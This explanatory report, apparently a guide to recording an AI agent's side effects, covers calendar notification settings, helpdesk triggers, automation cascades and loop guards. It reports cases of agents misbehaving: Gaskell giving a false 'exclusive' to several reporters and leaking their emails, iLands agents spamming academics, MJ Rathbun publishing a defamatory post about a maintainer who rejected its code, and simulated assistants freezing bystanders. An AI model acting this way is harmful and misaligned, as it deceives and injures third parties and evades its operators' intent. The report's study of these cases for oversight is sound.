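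The 45 risky workflows that Cordon intercepted combine nine types of existing defence with five types of risk. Without protection, the agent carried out the risky action in all 45. Stand-ins modelled on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Chen and colleagues also built the stand-ins, so the size of Cordon's lead may differ on other tasks or against commercial products. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

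Chen and colleagues report that Cordon cut average task time by 24.6 to 27.9%, but this excludes the wait for approval. With the wait included, the average rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted everything. It fell to 23.6 seconds when the approver rejected risky tasks, because those tasks ended early.

For the office task, the outbox would let the manager see the projector order and the report's 12 recipients together before anything left the firm. The manager might notice the consultant's address and remove it. But the seller can't issue an order number until it receives the order, so any step that needs the number has to wait. Cordon can also hold the request to move the meeting, but once it releases the request, the calendar service controls which guests get an email.

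## Listing who is notified when an agent edits, shares or invites

When an agent moves a client meeting to Thursday, the calendar service may also email the guests, even if the tool call doesn't mention email. If the caller omits the notification setting, the service applies a default, which can differ between two ways of accessing the same calendar. A manager who reads "Moved client meeting (12 invitees)" can't tell which invitees were notified of the change. The manifest should list these notices, whether or not they change how the firm classes the action.

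### Google Calendar

Programs can create and change Google Calendar events through an *API*, an interface for software. According to *Events*, part of Google's reference for this API, the sendUpdates setting determines whom Google Calendar notifies. With "all", it notifies every guest; with "externalOnly", only guests who don't use Google Calendar; and with "none", nobody.

Suppose six of the meeting's eleven individual guests and all 40 group members use Google Calendar, while the other five guests use other calendars. If the agent's account can also see who is in the group, "all" should notify up to 51 people and "externalOnly" five. Setting "none" should notify nobody, but Google warns that "some emails might still be sent", without specifying which. In *How can I prevent Google Calendar from sending updated invitations*, a user of the automation service Zapier reports that adding each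 new guest to a shared event sent an email to all the earlier guests, even with "none" set. This single report is unconfirmed, but it fits the warning. A manifest should record "none" as the agent's request, since it doesn't prove that nobody got an email.

Google introduced the "externalOnly" setting in October 2018 to keep guests on other systems up to date without sending its own users too many optional emails. Some of those systems would not update an event without an email, so that year Google made the "Don't send" option in Google Calendar apply only to guests who use Google Calendar, and still emailed everyone else. An agent that clicks "Don't send" in a browser should therefore get roughly the same result as "externalOnly", while an agent that passes "none" to the API asks Google not to notify the outside guests either. If a manifest described both as "notifications off", its reader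 could not tell which request the agent had made.

The outside guests may then lose the event. Google warns in a reference page for programmers, *Enum EventsResource.InsertRequest.SendUpdatesEnum*, that the "none" setting can leave events unsynced with external calendars or lose them altogether for some users. It recommends a separate import method for moving old calendars in bulk.

Guests who use Google Calendar are less likely to miss an update. According to Google's *Invite people to your Calendar event*, their calendars update even if the organiser sends no email, unless they have chosen not to add events automatically, or they accept events only from known senders and have no link to the organiser (no past interaction, saved contact or shared domain). Someone at a new client could easily fall into the second group. Even with the value "all", Google doesn't email guests who have opted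 out of notices about calendar changes, and it sends no emails about past events.

If the agent leaves out the notification setting, the result depends on whether it uses the API or Google's MCP server for Calendar, which has been in developer preview since April 2026. The API's default for a new event is "false", which isn't one of the three values but presumably means no notices. The office task involves changing an existing event, and the section of Google's *Events* on doing that gives no default for sendUpdates. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the server's tools for creating and updating events both email all guests by default. An agent that moves the client meeting with the update tool and leaves the setting out therefore asks Google to email up to 51 people.

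Google still labels the update tool as neither destructive nor open-world. Waghmare and Sufi's rule for turning such hints into classes would put the tool in R1 (act first, tell the user afterwards), even though it can send emails. The tool's reference also lists an "unspecified" notification level, whose effect depends on the action, so the safest approach is for the agent to set the level in every call.

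### Outlook, and calendars reached through a vendor

Microsoft states in its documentation for creating an Outlook event through Microsoft Graph, its API for Outlook and other services, that the server sends invitations to all attendees. Nicolas760 (2021), in *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*, asked Microsoft for an option to turn this off. A commenter added in 2022 that an older Microsoft interface could import meetings without notifying attendees but Graph could not, so firms that moved their calendars risked sending large numbers of invitations. Microsoft may have added an option since.

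Deleting events can send emails too. In *Deleting Outlook events sends a lot of emails*, a developer describes withdrawing an itinerary of many events, which sent a separate cancellation email for each one. An agent that undoes its own changes may therefore contact the same people again. If it moves the client meeting to Thursday and then back to Tuesday, with notifications on for both moves, it can cause 102 emails and leave the calendar as it was.

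Some agents reach calendars through a vendor such as Nylas, which offers one interface to several providers. Its notification setting is either on or off, and is on by default. Nylas staff explain in *Understanding notify_participants in the Calendar and Events API* that Nylas converts "on" to Google's "all" and "off" to "none", and has no equivalent of "externalOnly". Nylas rejects requests to turn notifications off for Outlook.

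The same forum thread shows why testing is useful. A Nylas employee first wrote that guests on Google Calendar would usually get a calendar notification and no email. The developer who had asked the question then sent invitations in all four combinations of company and ordinary Gmail accounts. Each combination produced emails with calendar attachments, and a second employee confirmed that this was normal.

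| Route | If the caller sets nothing | Can the caller suppress notices? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Calendar API, new event | Presumably no notices | Yes, but some emails may still go out |
| Google's MCP tools | Google emails all guests | Yes, for everyone or for Google Calendar guests only |
| Nylas with a Google calendar | Google notifies all guests | Yes, but only for everyone at once |
| Nylas with an Outlook calendar | Outlook notifies all attendees | No |
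| Microsoft Graph, new event | Outlook invites all attendees | Developers report no option |

### Shared files, mentions, tickets and comments

When an agent shares a Google Drive file with a person or a group, Google emails them unless the caller turns the email off, according to Google's *Method*. The caller can't turn it off when transferring a file to a new owner. The transfer also makes the previous owner an editor, so the manifest should mention that person too.

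The email setting isn't available for other kinds of sharing, such as a link that anyone can open, so an agent could make a confidential file public without any email that might alert a colleague. The lack of a notice is worth recording on the manifest.

On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, an agent can alert a whole team by typing the team's name after an @ sign. According to GitHub's *Configuring team notifications*, the team's members are notified if the team has notifications switched on. The agent can't control this except by leaving the mention out. Only the team's maintainers and the organisation's owners can switch the notifications off, an option GitHub announced in *Notifications for Team @mentions can now be disabled* (2023). Switching them off doesn't affect requests for the team to review code, and people who already follow a discussion still get its updates.

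According to GitHub's *About teams*, mentioning a team also notifies the members of its child teams. In GitHub's example, the Employees team contains Engineering, which contains Application Engineering, which contains Identity, so a mention of Employees can reach all four teams.

When an agent mentions a team on GitHub, its members can also receive notifications about later comments. According to GitHub's *Introducing Team Mentions*, mentioning a team subscribes every member to the issue (a discussion of a bug or a task). If an agent mentions a team of 30 and ten more comments follow, those 11 posts can produce up to 330 notifications, even if the agent wrote only the first post.

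Helpdesks vary more, because an administrator usually sets the rules for who gets an email when a ticket changes. The recipients are typically the customer, the assigned staff member and anyone copied in. The tool call that closes the ticket may have no setting to override those rules. For the office task, the manifest's author should look up the rule for closed tickets and check this ticket's history for the notice. Reassigning a ticket usually alerts the new assignee, but the previous one may get no notice and keep working on it.

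An agent's comment on a shared document may alert the document's owner, the people already in the discussion and anyone watching the document. Each of them may have chosen to get an email, a phone alert or nothing. The agent can see the names mentioned in the comment but often can't see who is watching, so "notified two people" may be too low. "Mentioned two people; watchers unknown" is a safer entry for the agent's record.

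### From addresses to people

The client meeting's *fan-out* (the number of recipients or systems that one action reaches) is at most 51 people before anyone forwards the invitation. The total is lower if some people are invited both individually and through the group. With three such people, it is 48.

If the organiser can view the group's members, Google emails each of them an invitation. Otherwise it sends one invitation to the group, and what each member receives may depend on the group's delivery settings. The same guest list can therefore result in 51 emails from Google Calendar or 12.

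The guest list the calendar returns may also be incomplete. According to Google's *Events*, the service can still be listing the members of a large group after the call has returned, and it marks the group's entry "inProgress" until it finishes. Programs can also cap the number of guests in a response. If the event has more guests than the cap, Google returns only the participant whose calendar it is. A separate field shows that guests may be missing, and anyone who counts names without checking it could report one guest instead of 12.

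Some addresses don't belong to one person. Microsoft lets an administrator give a meeting room or a projector its own mailbox, which people can then invite to meetings. The server accepts or declines the invitation and updates the mailbox's calendar if the meeting moves. Other addresses are shared inboxes, so a message to a client's general enquiries address might reach six people, or nobody during a holiday.

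Delegates also make it harder to count who is notified. In Microsoft's *Create Outlook events in a shared or delegated calendar*, Adele has permission to edit Alex's calendar and sends an invitation on his behalf while signed in as herself. A delegate like her can see that Alex's meeting has moved even if she isn't on the guest list. If she also handles his invitations, Alex may not see the notice himself.

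Google also lets guests invite others by default, and an email rule may forward a copy of the invitation automatically. A guest can also record how many additional people they are bringing without giving names or addresses. If two guests each invite a colleague and a third adds two unnamed people, the maximum rises from 51 to 55.

tianpan.co's *The Reply-All That Wasn't* tells of an agent that was asked to let Karen know a job was finished. It emailed the address of Karen's team, and 40 inboxes received an internal update that included a frank remark about a customer. One of the inboxes was the customer's. The post gives no source for the story, so it is best read as an illustration.

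Its remedy is for ordinary software to look up each address in the firm's directory before the agent sends anything, then ask the user to confirm any message to an outsider or to more than ten colleagues. This should catch the firm's own mailing groups. But the firm's directory won't list the members of a group run by the client, so the software may detect only one outside address.

### Writing the entry

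The same post recommends logging two counts for every message: how many recipients the agent intended and how many the receiving system got. A difference between them can reveal a mistaken address. But if the receiving system gets a single group address, both counts are one even when 40 people read the message. A manifest should instead record addresses, people and deliveries separately.

| Count | Client meeting | Where the number comes from |
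|---|---|---|
| Addresses named | 12 | The event's guest list |
| People possibly reached | Up to 51, before forwarding | The guest list and the group's membership that day |
| Deliveries confirmed | 0 | No proof of delivery by the closing time |

The last count starts at zero because a successful call doesn't prove that anyone received a notice. In *Create Event API Not Sending Attendees Email or Adding to Calendar*, a Microsoft Graph user found that the event existed but the organiser had received a delivery failure for all the attendees. Nylas describes a similar fault that apparently affects events created through the API but not those created in Microsoft's own interface. A manager who tests the calendar by hand could therefore see invitations arrive and wrongly assume that the agent's did too.

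The author should note the group's size on the day, since people join and leave. If the author can't see the membership, the count of people should be "unknown" rather than 12. A full entry for the meeting might read: "Moved client meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. Asked Google to email all guests: 12 addresses, one of them a group of 40, so up to 51 people before forwarding. No deliveries confirmed by 17:00." This is longer than the original line, but the manager can act on it, for example by ringing the client to make sure they know about the change.

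### What silence costs

Agents can edit quickly, so it is tempting to turn notices off. If an agent corrects the meeting's description ten times with notices on, it can cause 510 emails. Guests may then stop reading them and miss the one about the new day.

There are other good reasons not to send notifications. The 2021 request to Microsoft, *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*, mentions copying past events between systems, which no longer need invitations, and cases where the attendees learn of the change in another way.

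But a change of day is worth an email. Without one, only guests who check the calendar before they set off will see the change. If 51 people each spend ten seconds on the email, that takes eight and a half minutes in total. A single client who travels to the office on Tuesday loses more time than that, and the firm may lose some goodwill. Google recommends sending the emails so that guests are aware of the event and its updates.

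For the client meeting, the agent could use "externalOnly" for minor corrections and "all" when it changes the day. Outside guests would still get an email for each correction, because their calendars may depend on those emails. Better still, the agent could finish the corrections first and send everything in one update.

The "externalOnly" option isn't available on every route. The developer who tested Nylas kept notices off for Google calendars and accepted that guests who used other providers would not be notified. That was reasonable for her because most of her users' events were internal to one company, but it would not suit a meeting with clients.

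If an agent turns notices off, the manifest should list the people the agent didn't notify. In the office example, the five guests on other calendars are most at risk, and the manager can still phone them before Tuesday.

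## Recording replies and other reactions to an agent's messages

When a client reads an email moving Tuesday's meeting to Thursday, it takes a little of her time and changes when she expects the meeting. She may also act on it, for example by changing her train ticket. If she clicks "accept" and writes nothing, the firm's calendar shows her acceptance, but the manager doesn't learn about the train ticket.

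### Changes in what people believe

In *Epistemic Side Effects*, a talk on AI safety, McIlraith (2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change to the knowledge or beliefs of others that the system's objective allowed but did not specify. For example, you see her pick up her car keys and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that she is going out in the car. She eats the cake in the fridge, and you go on expecting cake after dinner. She changes your password, and you no longer know how to get into your account.

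Even a true statement can do harm if the listener holds a false belief. In another of her examples, she correctly tells you that the mall is open and you go because of what she said, but there is a pandemic and the mall is full of very sick people.

The office task could produce all of these. A guest might infer from the new date that the firm is in trouble, and a group member who missed the notice might still expect a meeting on Tuesday. After the agent deletes the shared folder, a colleague no longer knows where to find a contract. A client who correctly reads that the meeting is on Thursday may still think the firm is in its old building and go to the wrong address.

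McIlraith argues that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect a belief. Her group's remedy is to train an agent to consider how its actions will affect other people's future well-being and their ability to act. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) reports that an extension of an earlier training method avoids some of these effects in certain cases, and calls the rest an important challenge. The manifest's author therefore can't assume that the agent avoided them, but can keep the exact wording of each message, which is the best evidence inside the firm of what a reader probably came to believe.

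### One exclusive, several reporters

An AI agent named Gaskell emailed a Semafor reporter about a networking event that seven agents were organising under three human overseers. The reporter asked whether Gaskell had offered the same "exclusive" to anyone else, which it had. Gaskell declined to share its contact list, which it called confidential. But when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions, it supplied the names of other reporters and some of their emails.

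Those logs revealed that the offered exclusive was not exclusive. They could not show whether a reporter believed the offer and put other work aside for it, and Semafor does not report that anyone did. The disclosure also affected the other reporters, who presumably hadn't expected a competitor to read their emails. The agent's log would record it only as another reply to Semafor. Khubair Nazir, the student behind the project, told Semafor that the agents don't know the difference between public and private conversation.

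The manifest line "Emailed reporters about the event" would be accurate but would leave out what the agent promised them. "Offered each reporter an exclusive" includes the promise, and anyone who also sees the number of recipients can tell that it was false.

### Forty emails to one professor

People use iLands, an online platform, to set up AI agents that look for paid work and can spend the earnings on their own computing costs. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reported that in September 2026 these agents were emailing journalists, lawyers and academics with unwanted offers, such as fact-checking an article for $20. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, estimated that he had received about 40 of these emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money in some way.

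An agent that wrote to Sebo once could truthfully log one relevant email to one academic. Only Sebo and the platform could see that the total was 40. If he spent 30 seconds on each email, they took him 20 minutes. A single agent can also send a burst of emails, and a writer at AI Weirdness describes receiving six within a minute.

Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo and said a review had found no human orchestration behind the emails. The platform added an unsubscribe link, and Tang said it was also reviewing limits on how often agents write and ways to stop several of them from contacting the same person. Preventing that overlap requires a record shared between agents. A firm that runs more than one agent also needs a shared record, with a count of messages per recipient.

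### A blog post about a volunteer

In February 2026 an account named MJ Rathbun, apparently an AI agent, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The account then published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact and used personal information from the internet.

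Others could check the public part of this. The programmer Willison (2026) described the closed request and the account's reply, which linked to the post. However, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* noted that nobody could tell from the information then online whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one.

An anonymous operator later came forward and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. His only activity logs were of the account's actions on GitHub, which showed that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity. That timing fits an agent running by itself but doesn't rule out an instruction from its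 operator.

A log of the account's actions would include the code change, the post and a later apology. It would leave out the hours Shambaugh spent that same day drafting a public response, and what readers concluded. By Shambaugh's estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its post directly. His estimate can't establish how most readers reacted, but it does show that the post persuaded some strangers. The post was still online after the apology, and he also worries about future readers, such as an employer who asks a chatbot to review his job application.

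The operator had told the agent to blog about its work, partly so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. If that account is true, the blog that served as the operator's record of the agent's work also hurt a third party.

The press coverage caused further damage. Ars Technica, a technology news site, ran a story about the attack with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he never wrote. According to 404 Media, one of the story's two reporters said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had used a ChatGPT paraphrase by mistake. The site retracted the story, and Shambaugh reports that some people took the vaguely worded retraction to mean that the attack itself was in doubt. Ars Technica later dismissed the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

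Without the agent's post, the story would not have existed and the reporter presumably would not have been dismissed. But he chose to use ChatGPT and his employer chose to dismiss him, so it seems odd to list his lost job among the agent's actions.

### Where to stop when people choose how to react

The same difficulty comes up in the office task. Suppose that on Wednesday a guest replies to the rescheduled invitation. She writes that Thursday suits her and that she has paid €40 to change her train. She used the free Tuesday to meet another supplier, which will now get her firm's spring order. She chose each of these reactions, unlike an automatic reply, which nobody chose to send. The table shows which of them would be listed under three possible rules.

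| What the guest did | Would it not have happened otherwise? | Was it foreseeable? | Did the agent request it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted Thursday | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid €40 to change her train | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gave the spring order to another supplier | Probably | Doubtful | No |

The rule that a reaction counts if it would not have happened otherwise probably covers everything in her reply. It also covers whatever the other supplier does with the order, and whatever follows from that, so the list has no natural end. She might have met the other supplier the week after anyway, so the author has to guess what would have happened without the message. The rule can also miss an effect that has many causes. If any one of the 40 emails had not been sent, Sebo's inbox would have been almost as cluttered, so the rule does not attribute the clutter to any of them.

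An act's consequences can continue indefinitely, so courts often limit liability to those that were foreseeable. The leading case, The Wagon Mound, is named after a ship that leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour in 1951. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and damaged the wharf. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the company operating the ship was not liable for the fire, because a reasonable person in its position could not have foreseen that this oil would burn on water. The kind of damage must be foreseeable, but the exact details needn't be. By this standard the manager should expect some guests to pay for new train tickets, even without knowing that one will pay €40.

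This rule's weakness is that people can disagree about what was foreseeable. In 1966 the Privy Council considered the same fire again, in a claim by the owners of two damaged ships. The evidence was different, and this time the company lost because its engineer ought to have recognised a small but real risk of fire. People could also disagree about whether the loss of the spring order was foreseeable. Most managers wouldn't expect to lose an order over a two-day delay, but one who knew that the client was comparing suppliers might.

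Lawyers also ask whether another person's *intervening act* broke the chain between the original act and the damage. In The Oropesa (1943), the captain of a ship damaged in a collision set out by lifeboat to confer with the other ship's captain, and several men drowned when the boat capsized. The English Court of Appeal held that his decision did not break the chain because it was a reasonable response to the emergency. In R v Kennedy (2007), a criminal case, a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords found the supplier not guilty of manslaughter because the dead man had made a free and informed choice. Changing a train ticket is more like the captain's decision, since the guest had to respond to the new date somehow, but nothing about the new date required her to change suppliers.

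Counting only requested reactions is the easiest rule to apply, because the request is in the agent's message. But it would record the guest's acceptance and leave out the €40, which is the part that cost a third party money.

In *Avoiding harm*, a chapter of its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic generally considers direct harms worse than *facilitated* harms, which occur through the free actions of a third party. It also holds behaviour that nobody asked for to a higher standard than instructed behaviour. On this view, the attack on Shambaugh was a direct harm, and any insults from people who read the post were facilitated harms.

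These legal and ethical tests decide who is to blame or who must pay. A manifest doesn't have to settle either question, so its author can list the lost order without blaming the agent for it, just as the Privy Council could clear the company without denying that its oil had burned. It seems best to look for foreseeable reactions first, and then add any others that people report. Each entry should state whose choice the reaction was and how the author knows about it, as in "Guest paid €40 to change her train (her choice; reported in her reply)." The author needn't investigate what the other supplier did with the spring order.

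### People who lose options and never reply

Some people are affected without receiving any message they could answer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of an AI assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that other team members find it harder to arrange their own work. They call this *bystander disempowerment* and measure it by how much a bystander's actions still influence what happens:

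E = I(A<sub>0:H−1</sub>; S<sub>H</sub> | S<sub>0</sub> = s)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *E* is how much knowing the bystander's next *H* actions, starting from situation *s*, reduces uncertainty about the situation that follows them. If every sequence of actions leaves the bystander in the same place, and nothing else changes, *E* is zero. The researchers add up *E* over a whole run, giving later steps less weight, and compare the total with the total under an assistant that acts at random. They count a lower total as disempowerment.

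They tested this in 400 simulated five-by-five grids, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. Each grid contained a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes that could block the way. They trained assistants with two different objectives. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's ability and objective.

Both extremes come from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when it tried to infer the user's goal and help with it, and in 27% when it tried to maximise the user's influence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. Some harm came from inaction. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant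 left the box in place because moving it would not have helped the user.

In a further test, the assistant received reward for the influence of both the user and the bystander. In the 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's influence in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how well the user did.

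These percentages are very weak evidence about offices. The simulated world is a grid of 25 squares, so a single box can close off a large part of it. The simulated bystanders plan their routes by a fixed method and never adapt to the assistant, whereas a colleague who can't get a room can complain, swap with someone or meet in a café. The experiments do show that training an assistant to help one person can be enough to make it take options away from another, even with no malicious aim.

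A list of replies won't reveal this kind of loss. If moving the client meeting took Thursday's last free slot in the firm's only large room, a colleague who wanted the room would see it was full and go elsewhere, probably without writing to anyone. But the room's calendar is inside the observation boundary, so the author can check it and add "took the last free slot in the large room on Thursday" to the entry.

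## Tracing automations and feedback loops

Software can react to an agent's change within seconds, while a person may take a day. Closing a support ticket, for example, can trigger an email and an invoice that nobody chose to send that day. Whoever wrote the rules that trigger them may have done so years ago and since left the firm.

### How one edit starts another

According to Zendesk, which makes helpdesk software, its ticket triggers run immediately after someone creates or updates a ticket. Each trigger performs its actions if the ticket meets its conditions, such as "status changed to solved". According to Zammad's *How Do Trigger Work*, triggers in Zammad, another helpdesk program, can change the ticket, email or text the customer or every member of staff, and send a webhook.

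Zendesk's *Essential facts for triggers* points out that one trigger's actions can affect other triggers. Suppose one rule adds the tag "done" to every solved ticket, and a second rule bills the customer for every ticket with that tag. Marking a ticket solved then bills the customer, but a search of the rules for "solved" will find only the tagging rule.

To set up a webhook, someone registers a web address with the helpdesk and chooses an event that will trigger a message to that address. The helpdesk records the address but not what the program there does with the message.

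With *scheduled polling*, an outside program checks the helpdesk at intervals for changes. It needs only a login, so a list of webhooks won't include it. It can also react long after the agent has finished. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, explains that the open-source agent framework OpenClaw prompts its agents every 30 minutes by default to look for anything that needs attention. A polling program needs a way to tell new items from old ones. When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to emails it had already answered. They eventually restricted it to unread ones.

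A *no-code workflow* links several services through menus, so building one doesn't require programming. Pipedream, one provider, lets a user set up in a few steps an email that goes out whenever a Zendesk ticket is solved. The workflow then runs continuously on Pipedream's servers, outside both the helpdesk's systems and the firm's.

### The closed ticket, step by step

Suppose the agent's account can read the firm's helpdesk but not its workflow service, chat or accounts. Closing the ticket could then start the following chain of events.

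| Step | What happens | Can the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent closes the ticket | Yes, in the response to its call |
| 2 | A helpdesk trigger emails the customer | Yes, in the ticket's history |
| 3 | Another trigger sends a webhook to the workflow service | Yes, but only that the trigger ran |
| 4 | The workflow starts | No; this is the first step it cannot see |
| 5 | The workflow posts "ticket closed" in the sales team's chat | No |
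| 6 | The workflow has the accounting program issue an invoice | No |

The customer now gets a bill for the support, even though the firm hasn't fixed their problem. The agent can't see the invoice, but the firm's bookkeeper can, so the manifest's author can find it by asking the bookkeeper.

Even step 2 depends on the details of the call, so the new status alone doesn't prove that the customer got an email. Zendesk publishes a recipe for a trigger that emails customers about solved tickets. The trigger fires only if the status has changed to solved, the update includes a public comment, and a staff member made the update. If the agent solves the ticket without a public comment, this trigger sends nothing. If the helpdesk also has a general trigger that emails customers about every update, she may get two emails, so Zendesk tells administrators to adjust such triggers.

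### Taking an inventory of triggers

Before the agent acts, the author can look for automation rules that the agent's calls may trigger. This search has three parts, and each misses something.

1. **List the rules and subscriptions in every system the agent will change.** Zendesk's interface for programs returns a list of triggers, and Zendesk lets the caller sort it by how often each ran in the last hour, day or week. A rule that runs only at the end of the quarter will be near the bottom, so it is worth reading the whole list. For each rule, note what it changes and then look for other rules that react to that change.
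2. **Ask each system's administrator.** An administrator may know which program lies behind a webhook address and who set it up. Some firms write down how they manage their rules. GitLab's *Triggers*, for example, is a guide for the software company's staff on creating and editing its Zendesk triggers.
3. **Test with a harmless record.** Create a ticket for an invented customer whose email address the tester controls. Close it exactly as the agent will, with the same account, status and type of comment. Then check the inbox, the chat and the accounts, and check them again the next day. Warn the bookkeeper first, because the test may issue a real invoice.

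The list reveals some outside workflows. For instance, the published code for Pipedream's "ticket solved" component sets up a webhook and a trigger in Zendesk with recognisable names. These entries show that a workflow exists but not what it does next. The list also misses programs that poll the helpdesk. An administrator may know about those, but probably not about a workflow that a colleague built in a personal account.

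The test can uncover automations that nobody remembered, but only if the invented ticket meets their conditions. A rule that bills customers with a paid contract won't run for a customer without one. Copying more details from the real ticket would trigger more rules, but it would also make the test riskier.

The largest gap is rules in accounts that neither the agent nor the firm can read. Suppose the customer's email system forwards every "ticket closed" message to her purchasing department, where another program releases a payment withheld during the dispute. The firm's helpdesk doesn't list that rule, its administrator doesn't know about it, and the invented customer doesn't have it. The manifest could include this entry: "Closed ticket. One helpdesk trigger emailed the customer and another called a workflow service. Workflow not checked. Customer's own automations unknown."

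### How large a cascade can get

Let *R* be the average number of further events that each event causes directly. One event causes *R* more on average, those cause *R*² more, and so on. The expected total, including the original event, is:

T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Everything after the 1 is *R* times the whole series, so T = 1 + RT. If *R* is below 1, this gives:

T = 1/(1 − R)

At *R* = 0.8 the expected total is five events, the original and four more. At 0.9 it is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. A new automation that raises *R* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the expected total, even though it directly adds only one event for every ten. If *R* is 1 or more, the terms never shrink and the expected total grows without limit.

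A firm can estimate *R* from its logs. If the logs contain 1,000 events in a month and automations caused 800 of them, *R* is 0.8. The other 200 events each started a chain of five events on average, including the first. The estimate is too low if some automated events occurred in systems whose logs the firm doesn't have.

The formula also assumes that *R* stays the same along the chain. Averages can also mislead about a single case. For example, a rule might do nothing half the time and cause three events the other half, each of which can set off the same rule. *R* is 1.5, so the expected total is unlimited, but a single test has an even chance of causing nothing. An author who suspects a loop should run more than one test.

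### The $23 million book about flies

Sometimes the number of events stays small while the amounts grow. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes two Amazon booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, who each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54.

Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be the cheaper of the two. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by:

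0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate the prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. The table starts with profnath's price on the day Eisen's lab noticed the listing, and all later prices are calculated from the two multipliers.

| Rounds | profnath | bordeebook | Eisen's figure for bordeebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 | Not given |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 | Nearly $2.8 million |
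| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $18,651,735 | $23,698,690 | $23,698,655.93 |

After ten rounds, the calculated price is within $40 of the peak Eisen recorded on 18 April. The Register (2011) reported the same multipliers but took them from Eisen, so both accounts depend on one observer. The close match is still strong evidence that the sellers' software was following these two rules.

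Each rule makes some sense on its own. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed a price high enough to cover the purchase. But neither rule had an upper limit, and neither contained the product of the two multipliers. The sellers' prices affected each other through Amazon's public price list, a hidden channel of the kind Cheriton and Skeen described.

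Somebody eventually noticed, and on 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97, again 1.270589 times profnath's. If both rules had stayed in place, the price would have passed its old peak in 51 days.

In this loop, each price change caused exactly one more, so *R* was 1. An agent making the changes for either seller could have kept an accurate manifest by adding one short line a day.

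### Loop guards

Several services try to stop loops automatically, either by labelling automatic events or by counting them.

Email has used a label for automatic replies since 2004, when Moore's *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (2004) proposed that each one carry an "Auto-Submitted" header, a line that mail programs can read. Automatic responders should not answer any message in which this header has a value other than "no". Moore also recommends that an out-of-office program wait seven days by default before it sends the same notice to the same person again. Two responders that ignore this advice could answer each other forever, with *R* equal to 1. In what Moore calls "sorcerer's apprentice mode", each message causes several more, and *R* is above 1. To reduce that risk, an automatic response should generally have only one recipient. These recommendations work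 only if the people who write responders follow them.

On GitHub, a workflow is a set of automatic steps that can start when someone changes a project's code. If a workflow itself changes the code using GitHub's built-in credential, the change normally doesn't start another workflow. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* lists two exceptions. Explicit requests to start a workflow always work, and when a workflow opens or updates a pull request (a proposed code change), the resulting workflows wait for a person to approve them. If the workflow uses a personal access token instead, its changes can start other workflows as usual. An author should therefore note which credential the agent used.

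AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running code in response to events, detects loops by counting runs instead. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains that supported services attach a counter to each event and pass it along the chain. When a chain has run the same function about 16 times, Lambda blocks the next run. AWS extended this to all its commercial regions on 31 August (AWS, 2026). The warning email can take up to three and a half hours to arrive, and AWS sends at most one per function per day. About 16 runs have already happened by the time Lambda stops a loop, so if each one emailed a customer, the manifest should list all of those emails.

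In Salesforce, a program for managing customer records, a trigger can change a record and so set off further triggers. Salesforce limits the depth of such a chain to 16, but that doesn't limit how many further events each event can set off. If every event set off two more, 16 levels would contain 65,535 events. Other limits help limit this branching. For example, the documentation from Conga, whose products run on Salesforce, lists a maximum of 150 database-changing statements.

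### Loops that cross two services

All these guards depend on a label or a count, which usually disappears when the chain enters another service. Suppose the office workflow also writes "invoice issued" on the ticket, and the helpdesk sends its webhook after every ticket update. The note is an update, so the helpdesk sends another webhook, and the workflow issues another invoice and writes another note.

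The helpdesk treats each note as a new request from an outside program, and the workflow service treats each webhook as a new event. Neither service records a chain of more than a step or two, so a limit of 16 steps in either would never be reached, and the customer could get an invoice every few seconds.

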